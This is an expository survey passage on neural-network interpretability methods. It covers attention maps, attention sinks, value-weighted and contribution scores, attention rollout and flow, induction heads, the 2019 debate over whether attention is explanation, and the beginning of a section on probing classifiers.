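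Such findings describe the model, but they are easily mistaken for findings about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because they can all give importance to variables that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus some noise, and $x_2$ is a separate measurement of the same noise. The best prediction of the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, so all four methods will give $x_2$ a score, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about the signal. That score correctly describes the model, which does subtract $x_2$, but it is not evidence that $x_2$ and the signal are related.

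A sound attribution supports one of two kinds of statement. The first is about sensitivity, for instance that a small change to the embedding of "Colosseum" would change the logit for "Rome" at a certain rate. The second is about shared credit, for instance that "Colosseum" accounts for a certain part of the difference between this logit and the logit at a stated baseline. Both relate the input to the output but don't describe the computation between them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the interactions between the input features or the logic employed by the network".

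For a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, the gradient at the input (1, 2, 3) is 1 for each number, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1, 2 and 3. The scores are the same whether the network computes $x+y$ or $y+z$ first, so they don't show the order in which it adds the numbers.

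## Attention weights: where a head reads from, and what it passes on

A Transformer computes attention weights in the course of producing its output, so a researcher only has to record them, whereas attribution scores require a separate calculation on the trained network. Each weight also links two positions at a particular layer, which is more specific than a single score per input word. An attention map still gives only a partial view of the process, because a weight is just one of the factors that determine what a head passes on.

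### What the map plots and what it leaves out

An attention map shows the weights of one head in one layer as a grid. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the attention weight $a_{ij}$. Each row adds up to 1, and in a decoder-only model the mask sets all cells to the right of the diagonal to zero. For "The Colosseum is in", the grid has four rows and ten cells that can be above zero. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 of these grids for one prompt.

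The weights depend only on queries and keys, so the map does not show what the head takes from each position. That depends on the value vector and the output matrix, which combine into the projected value vector $u_j = W_O v_j$. The head would add $u_j$ to the residual stream if it put its whole weight on position $j$. It actually adds the sum of these vectors over all positions, each multiplied by its attention weight.

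The map also leaves out what happens outside the head. The residual connection adds the head's output to the position's earlier state, so a head at "in" that puts no weight on "in" doesn't erase that word. Other heads in the same layer add their own vectors, which may cancel this head's vector. The feed-forward block then applies a nonlinear function to the total, so even a small addition can have a large effect.

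### Three tokens, three contributions

In this example, a head reads from three tokens with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The dot product of each token's projected value vector with the row of the matrix $U$ for "Rome" gives the direct effect that token would have on the "Rome" logit through this head if its weight were 1. These effects are 0.1, 2.0 and −4.0.

| Token | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution |
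|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.18 |

The first token has by far the darkest cell in the map but makes the smallest contribution. It adds less than the third token subtracts, even though the third token's cell is almost invisible.

Even a correctly computed contribution doesn't predict the effect of every intervention. Replacing the first token's value vector with zeros lowers the head's push from 0.18 to 0.10, as the table implies. But masking the token makes the softmax divide its weight between the other two, which now get 0.75 and 0.25, and the push rises to 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.50. Although the first token passes on very little, its weight was keeping the other two tokens' effects small.

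Real models rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, so the logits are not exactly a sum of separate contributions either. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's direct contribution to the logit, calculated with the scale held fixed, with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and let the scale adjust. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without rescaling, the difference was zero. Both figures exclude the head's effect on the logit through later layers.

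### Attention sinks

In large language models, a token with a large attention weight normally contributes very little. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models.

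The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Instead, it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require attention sinks. In the task studied, each sequence starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. Shrinking the value vectors of all ordinary tokens would produce the zeros, but it would leave the head nothing to average at the trigger. Ran-Milo showed that a one-layer softmax model with an error close to zero must,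 with high probability, put a weight close to 1 on the marker at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink occurs in at least one layer at some position.

The same paper gives a version of attention that solves the task with no weight on the marker. This version replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. Trained models behaved as the theorems predict. The proof doesn't show that sinks in large models exist for this reason, but some real heads work this way. In 2025, Barbero and colleagues described a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

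The first token in particular becomes a sink because the mask lets it attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, whereas later positions mix several. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, imposed the same condition on position 16 by forcing all heads there to attend only to that position. They counted a head as having a sink at a token if its average weight on that token exceeded 0.3. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at position 16 rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, though in Mistral-7B the share rose only from 4% to 15%. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect in most of the models.

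GPT-2 seems to produce its sink in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found an average weight of 0.563 on the first position in the small model's middle and later layers. When they replaced the first position's learned position vector with the second's, the weight dropped to 0.017. Deleting the first token's own embedding left it at 0.561. The dark first column in GPT-2's maps therefore depends on the position and almost not at all on the word there. Many other models have sinks but lack one part of the circuit they identified, a constant added to every query, so those models must produce their sinks differently.

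Some newer designs reduce attention sinks with a gate that can scale down a head's output. The attention map then looks cleaner, but it doesn't show how open the gate is. A head can have a sharp map even when its gate is nearly closed and it passes on little.

### Adding the length and direction of the value vectors

The simplest repair is to include what the head takes from each token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that the token actually adds:

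$$\| a_{ij}\, u_j \|$$

Their method multiplies each value vector by the output matrix, scales the result by the attention weight and measures its length. For a whole layer, it first adds up the vectors that the heads take from the same token, so opposing vectors cancel. If the pushes in the three-token example were the head's entire output, the lengths would be 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20. The first token drops to last place, but the lengths don't show that the third token pushes against the other two, because a length has no sign.

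Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for this token, so the heads that attended to it most tended to take the shortest vectors from it, and its contribution was small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but attention weight was nearly unrelated to word frequency (0.06), so attention maps don't show that BERT discounts common words.

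"Attention is Not Only a Weight" also tests whether attention in a German-to-English translation model can identify which words correspond. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Two established alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Using vector length is a useful improvement, but people made the reference alignments, so the test measures agreement with human judgement. A model might translate a word correctly without relying on the alignment that people would choose.

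Value vectors at the sink are also short in current decoder-only models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the value vector of the first token, the sink, with a typical one in the same head. Across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, the median ratio of the sink vector's length to the typical vector's length ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The sink's vector also tended to point slightly away from the value vectors of other tokens.

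Direction matters because vectors can reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take it into account with a score that has three factors. Write $s_i$ for the combined output of all heads in a layer at position $i$:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\ \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|s_i\|}\ \cos(s_i, u_j)$$

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the token's vector and the layer's output. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights sum to exactly 1 over all tokens and heads. In the three-token example, with this head as the only one, they are 0.44, 1.67 and −1.11. A contribution weight can therefore be negative or greater than 1, unlike an ordinary share.

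Cunningham and Cirone calculated the average weight on the first token under three measures:

| Model | Attention weight | Weight times vector length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

In the larger model, the first token gets 71% of the attention but accounts for 14% of the output. In the smaller model, adding direction raises the figure from 0.147 to 0.243, contrary to the paper's general description that it lowers the figure further. The paper also lists the same three values for a 3B model as for the 8B model, which is probably a copying error. Contribution weights can be positive or negative, so a low average may partly reflect contributions that cancel.

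To test which score best identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in four language models by each score and set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero. Contribution weights predicted the damage best and raw attention weights worst. However, the main test protected the sinks from removal. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Cunningham and Cirone count this against attention weights, which they think wrongly rank sinks as important. But by the test's own standard, a token is important if removing it makes the model collapse, even if it carries no information about the text.

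Cunningham and Cirone found that LLaMA-3.1-8B got steadily worse at predicting text as they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero. They propose that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens, which would otherwise push the output in a common direction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value vector more simply, as a shared constant that attention adds at every position. The result fits both accounts, because a network trained with a constant in place will probably do worse without it, whether or not the constant cancels anything. Both accounts contradict the idea that the sink does nothing.

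### Following attention back through the layers

Including value vectors makes the analysis of a single layer more accurate, but it doesn't account for how hidden states mix information from different positions. In the first layer, a head that reads from "is" gets the embedding of "is". By layer 10, earlier heads may have copied information about the Colosseum to that position. A head with a weight of 0.8 on "is" may then be getting information about the Colosseum, and neither the attention map nor the length of the value vector can show this.

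Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both average the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$ and then make room for the residual connection by giving half of the total weight to a position's own earlier state:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A two-layer model given only the words "Colosseum" and "in" shows how the methods differ. In layer 1, "in" attends to "Colosseum" with a weight of 0.6 and to itself with 0.4. In layer 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The adjustment changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7 in layer 1, and to 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. "Colosseum" comes first, so it can only attend to itself and keeps a weight of 1 in both layers.

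Attention rollout treats these numbers as the proportions in which information mixes. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Information about "Colosseum" can reach the final state at "in" directly in layer 2 (0.1 × 1), or it can move to "in" in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2 (0.9 × 0.3). The total is 0.37, and the remaining 0.63 comes from "in" itself. Multiplying the two layers' matrices does this calculation for all positions at once.

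Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from the final state back to one input word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two paths to "Colosseum" carry 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4, and the path to "in" carries 0.7. These totals add up to more than 1 because the method computes the maximum for each word separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out effects, which they measured by replacing one word at a time with an "unknown" token.

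| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, where the raw weights had become almost uniform, tracing them back greatly improved the match. In layer 1, no mixing has happened yet, so the only change is the extra weight for the residual connection. That change made the match much worse, which suggests that a fixed weight of one half is a poor estimate of what the connection contributes. The success on the small model did not extend to DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema used gradients as the comparison there, and the final-layer correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

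Both methods still ignore value vectors and feed-forward blocks. They also average the heads, so a head that attends mostly to a sink counts as much as one that moves the landmark's name. Because all the weights are positive, the methods can't represent one layer cancelling what another has written. In a decoder-only model, their scores also shift towards the start of the text. In the example, the share of "in" that comes from itself shrinks with every layer in which it reads from "Colosseum", while "Colosseum" has no earlier token to read from. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with an encoder, warned about this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Sinks at the first position should make the bias worse.

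| Method | What it adds to the raw weight | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based weights | Length of the vector taken from each token | Direction relative to the output, earlier mixing, later layers |
| Contribution weights | Length and direction | Earlier mixing, later layers |
| Rollout | Paths through earlier layers, as proportions | Value vectors, feed-forward blocks, cancellation |
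| Flow | Paths through earlier layers, as capacities | Value vectors, feed-forward blocks, cancellation |

### Induction heads: a map that matches a role

In a review of experiments that remove heads, Kadem and Zheng (2026), *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend treating attention patterns as hypotheses that need an intervention to test them. Induction heads are the best-known case in which such a hypothesis has held up. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. After "The Colosseum is old. The Colosseum", for example, they make "is" more likely. At least two heads in different layers have to work together:

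1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position reads from the position before it and records which token it found. At the first "is", the hidden state now contains the information that "Colosseum" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Colosseum" has a query that matches keys with this information. It puts its weight on the first "is".
3. Its value and output matrices turn what it reads into a higher logit for "is".

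*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models also have heads that copy tokens, but the large gain in in-context learning appears only in models with two or more layers, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in succession.

If this account is right, the map should show the induction head attending to whatever followed the current token last time. Researchers can check this on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.869 and 0.978 on this test, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. However, the map can confirm only the second step. Whether the head copies what it reads depends on the value and output matrices, so *Rethinking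 the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a 66-billion-parameter model, scored each head separately for matching and for copying.

The most direct test is to intervene on the weights. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing 1% of these heads substantially reduced models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. When the researchers kept the heads but blocked only their attention to the token after the earlier match, performance fell about as far as when they removed the heads. This is strong evidence that the pattern in the map makes these heads useful, because the intervention blocked only that pattern.

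However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular head matters. *Reading Without a Reader* also compares how removing a model's single best induction head and removing random heads affect a copying task. The difference was clear in OPT-125m and two Pythia models but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, even though the heads there also had high scores. This may be because GPT-2 has other induction heads that can do the same job.

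An induction head's map also doesn't show how the head found the right token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identified other heads that help the model infer which hidden pattern a sequence follows. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero made the induction heads attend to the correct token less often. The induction heads' own matrices were unchanged, but their attention weights changed because their queries and keys depend on what other heads have written into the residual stream.

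## The dispute over attention as explanation

Many people use attention maps more simply than the studies of induction heads do, highlighting the words with the largest weights and presenting them as the reasons for a prediction. In 2019, three papers tested this practice and disagreed about it. Most of their models were recurrent networks rather than Transformers. These networks read a text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier makes its prediction from the average. Each word usually gets exactly one weight, so it is easy to read the map as a list of reasons.

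### Two premises and their tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that this list is misleading. Their argument has two premises about how weights should behave if they explain a prediction:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights explain the prediction just as well as the original ones.

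They tested both on eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets, mainly with a BiLSTM, a common type of recurrent network. For the first premise they used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table shows the average τ between attention weights and each of the other measures, with a range where the average differs between classes.

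| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, whole (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

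The BiLSTM's attention weights agree only weakly with the gradients. On every dataset but one, gradients and leave-one-out agree better with each other than with the attention weights. The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weaker in the BiLSTM because each hidden state may contain information from the whole text, while the attention map assigns that state's weight to a single word.

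That is plausible, but part of the difference is arithmetic. Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient through the attention weights to measure how the output responds to a word while its weight stays the same. In the averaging model, the resulting score is roughly the attention weight times the size of the word's push on the output, so they were comparing the weight with a product that contains it.

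To test the second premise, they first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when a single word had held most of the weight. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", and the model's output was 0.01. The search moved the weight to "was", and the output was still 0.01. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words are nearly enough to determine a positive diagnosis, and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

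Such results are possible because the output also depends on the hidden states that the attention weights multiply. If every hidden state on its own would give a logit of 2.0, any weights that add up to 1 will also give 2.0.

### Removing weights one after another

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that the attention layer receives, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their four datasets covered question topics and review ratings, with five or ten classes each.

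Removing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in the main type of model tested, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because that model's final attention layer typically assigned weights to ten or fewer sentences, not hundreds of words.

Next they removed attention weights in order of size until the class changed, then did the same in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. For a logit, that gradient measures how much a word would push the logit if it had full weight, which an attention map does not show. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, the attention order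 did about as well as the gradient order or better.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's. Serrano and Smith also find that the weights often rank the hidden states themselves poorly, so the problem is not only that the encoder mixes information across tokens and makes it misleading to label each hidden state with a single token.

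### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the second premise. One of their objections is that a trained model computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead set alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, and never produced a model that would compute those weights itself.

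*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states a similar concern as a general condition. It defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training has prepared it for the altered states. Attention weights set by hand fail the second requirement, but this matters less when the intervention has no effect. A change in the output might have been due to the unfamiliar weights, but the output stayed the same, which is good evidence that it depended little on where the attention weight was.

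Wiegreffe and Pinter also object on logical grounds that attention weights provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces all their hidden states to one number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for alternative weights that a model computes for itself. They trained a second network, the adversary $a$, against the original network $b$ with this loss:

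$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the distance between the two networks' predictions, which training penalises. The second measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. On IMDb, one adversary classified reviews as well as the original, with predictions that differed by 0.022 on average. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. This result supports much of the claim that the reply criticises, although on the diabetes task a difference of that size made the adversary less accurate. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging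 whether one sentence follows from another.

To test whether the adversary's weights are as good as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed weights from different sources. The table shows its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
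| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the most on three of the four tasks and practically tied on the fourth. On film reviews, the adversary's weights were worse than no weighting. Trained attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that the weights faithfully explain the network that computed them. A list of emotive words compiled by a person might also help the simple network without showing how the original one works.

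The adversaries are also limited as evidence, because each is a different network from the one being explained. One network may start with $x+y$ even if another computes $y+z$ first and their outputs always match. Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided a problem in Jain and Wallace's test, which gave the original network attention weights it would never compute, but they did so by using a different network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the critique by noting that a model's output doesn't uniquely determine its attention, which is also true of nearly every other internal quantity in a neural network.

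The most useful part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply may be a simpler control. They trained the recurrent network with equal attention weights for all words, which removes anything attention could contribute. F1 barely fell on two news datasets, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, but on the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets from their later experiments because a model that hardly needs attention is a poor test of what attention explains.

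### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that the dispute had overlooked an obvious question, which was why anyone would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. Most papers on the subject are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, which include gradient attribution, relevance propagation and the removal of words, are designed to provide one. They typically cover the whole path from the input embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point on that path, where the hidden states may already mix several words. Computing a gradient also takes only about one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is no reason to prefer attention.

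They also find it odd that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients. Anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use the gradients instead.

This argument is convincing about what the methods are designed to do, but they may not do it well. In the deletion tests by Jantsch and colleagues on a Llama model, simple attention weights came close to Integrated Gradients or beat it. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular saliency method, and they acknowledge that removing words can create inputs unlike anything in training. They also regard studying what attention heads do as a good research goal. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, report that people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, which is closer to studying what the heads do than to giving the reasons for a prediction.

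### Why agreement is weak evidence

The first premise is that gradients and leave-one-out are close enough to the truth to serve as a standard. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether such methods agree with each other. They compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two variants of SHAP, and LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. They tested these methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small Transformer, using five datasets.

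| Average Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Other methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

For the BiLSTM, attention looks like the outlier, as Jain and Wallace found. But for DistilBERT, where Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, the other methods agree with attention slightly more than they agree with each other, so a test based on agreement would favor attention. On single sentences from film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT dropped from 0.87 in the BiLSTM to 0.05 in DistilBERT.

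Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes such conflicts to differences in what the methods are mathematically designed to compute. Agreement doesn't show that the methods are right, either. In the earlier example of a capped sum, the gradient, gradient times input and leave-one-out all give each input a score of 0, although the two inputs together produce the entire output.

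The first premise therefore fails as a general standard. A narrower version survives because leave-one-out records what the model did when a word was missing. A τ of about 0.3 is a good reason not to use an attention map to predict the effect of deleting a word, even if that effect isn't the only sensible meaning of importance.

The second premise also fails if it means that a faithful explanation must be the only possible one. The remaining argument is a test of a specific causal claim. If the model classified the review as negative because it put its weight on "waste" rather than "was", then moving the weight should have changed the classification, but for that review it did not.

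*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) applies this kind of test to language models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which in their checks raised the average weight on such tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and may have become worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive.

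The experiment is too coarse to establish that in general. It confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, but the predictions that failed to improve depended on text 40 to 90 positions back. In OPT, the average attention weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Because the experiment changed all heads at once, it also provides little evidence about any particular head. For induction heads, blocking one specific attention pattern clearly did matter.

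### A model simple enough to solve

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, mathematically analyzed a text classifier simple enough for them to write down its gradient exactly. It has one attention layer with several heads. Each head attends to the text from a special classification token, and a linear layer turns the average of the heads' outputs into a score.

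For one head, write $x_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, $z_t = q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k}$ for its attention score before the softmax, and $p_t = w \cdot v_t$ for its push at full weight, where $w$ is the linear layer. The output is the weighted average of the pushes:

$$F = \sum_t a_t\,p_t$$

A change in $x_t$ affects this sum in two ways. It changes the value vector $v_t$, which enters the sum with weight $a_t$. It also changes the key $k_t$ and therefore the score $z_t$, and the softmax then adjusts all the weights. Raising $z_t$ increases $a_t$ at the rate $a_t(1-a_t)$ and reduces every other weight $a_s$ at the rate $a_s a_t$. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding push and adding them up gives

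$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_t} = a_t(1-a_t)\,p_t - \sum_{s \neq t} a_s a_t\,p_s = a_t\,(p_t - F)$$

The full gradient for any token other than the classification token, which also determines the query, is therefore

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \underbrace{a_t\,W_V^{\top} w}_{\text{value passed on}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{a_t\,(p_t - F)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K^{\top} q}_{\text{effect of the key on the weights}}$$

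The attention weight $a_t$ is a factor in both parts, which explains why attention and gradients correlate at all in such a model. The attention map omits everything else in the formula. Jain and Wallace removed the second part by holding the weights fixed.

The head from the previous section, with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and an output of 0.18, shows how differently the two parts can behave. The last column gives the exact change in the output when a mask removes the token and the softmax redistributes its weight.

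| Token | Weight $a_t$ | Push $p_t$ | Contribution $a_t p_t$ | Sensitivity to its score $a_t(p_t - F)$ | Change when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.064 | +0.32 |
| Second | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.273 | −0.32 |
| Third | 0.05 | −4.0 | −0.20 | −0.209 | +0.22 |

The first token contributes a positive amount, yet more attention to it would lower the output. Its push of 0.1 is below the average of 0.18, and any extra weight it gets comes from tokens with a higher average push. The sensitivities add up to zero because raising all three scores equally doesn't change the output. They predict the direction of each masking effect but not its size. Masking the first token has as large an effect as masking the second, though the first token's sensitivity is less than a quarter as large, because masking it removes 80% of the weight at once.

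Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights, because both account for the later linear layer and can be negative. They show that, for long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for a token is about 1.5 times the difference between the token's contribution and that of an "unknown" token in its place.

But their formula also exposes a weakness of gradient times input. In this model, gradient times input equals $a_t p_t + a_t(p_t - F)\,z_t$, which depends on the absolute level of the attention scores $z_t$. Scores of 3, 1.33 and 0.23 produce the weights in the table, and so do scores of 0, −1.67 and −2.77. Gradient times input gives the three tokens −0.11, 0.66 and −0.25 in the first case, and 0.08, −0.16 and 0.38 in the second. All three signs flip, although the weights, the pushes and the output are the same. If the weights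 are held fixed, the second term disappears and gradient times input equals each token's contribution, $a_t p_t$.

The model has only one layer, no residual connection and no feed-forward block, so the formula doesn't carry over to a full Transformer. With one layer, a token that gets no attention has a gradient of exactly zero. In a deeper network, earlier heads may have copied its information to other positions, so the output can depend heavily on a token that gets no attention in the last layer. Residual connections add further paths that bypass the attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer classifier and, for one negative review, compared LIME with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs. That suggests some connection, but they tested only one text and have no formula for the deeper model.

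## Probing: what can be decoded from a hidden state

An attention map doesn't show what information a hidden state contains, a problem that kept recurring in the dispute over attention. Probing tests this more directly. Researchers train a small model, the probe, to predict a property from the hidden states of a network whose weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new text, the property is decodable from those states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as one of the prominent ways of analysing language models, but also reviews many doubts about it. Most concern how much of the success is due to the network and how much to the probe.

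### From labelled prompts to a comparison of layers

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layer a landmark's country becomes decodable. The experiment has five steps:

1. Collect prompts like "The Colosseum is in" and label each one with the landmark's country.
2. Run the network on every prompt and save the hidden state at a chosen position after each layer, such as $h_4^{\ell}$ for the word "in".
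3. For each layer, train a separate probe on most of the saved states and their labels.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on the remaining prompts, and compare it with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common country.
5. Compare the layers. At layer 0 the probe can't beat the baseline, because "in" has the same embedding in every prompt. If accuracy jumps at layer 8, the country became decodable there.

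The most common kind of probe is linear:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$$

Each row of $W$ corresponds to one country. The country's score before the softmax is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, plus a constant from $b$. A linear probe can tell two countries apart only if a flat boundary separates their hidden states.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, a probe's error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth. The error fell at almost every block, although training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable.

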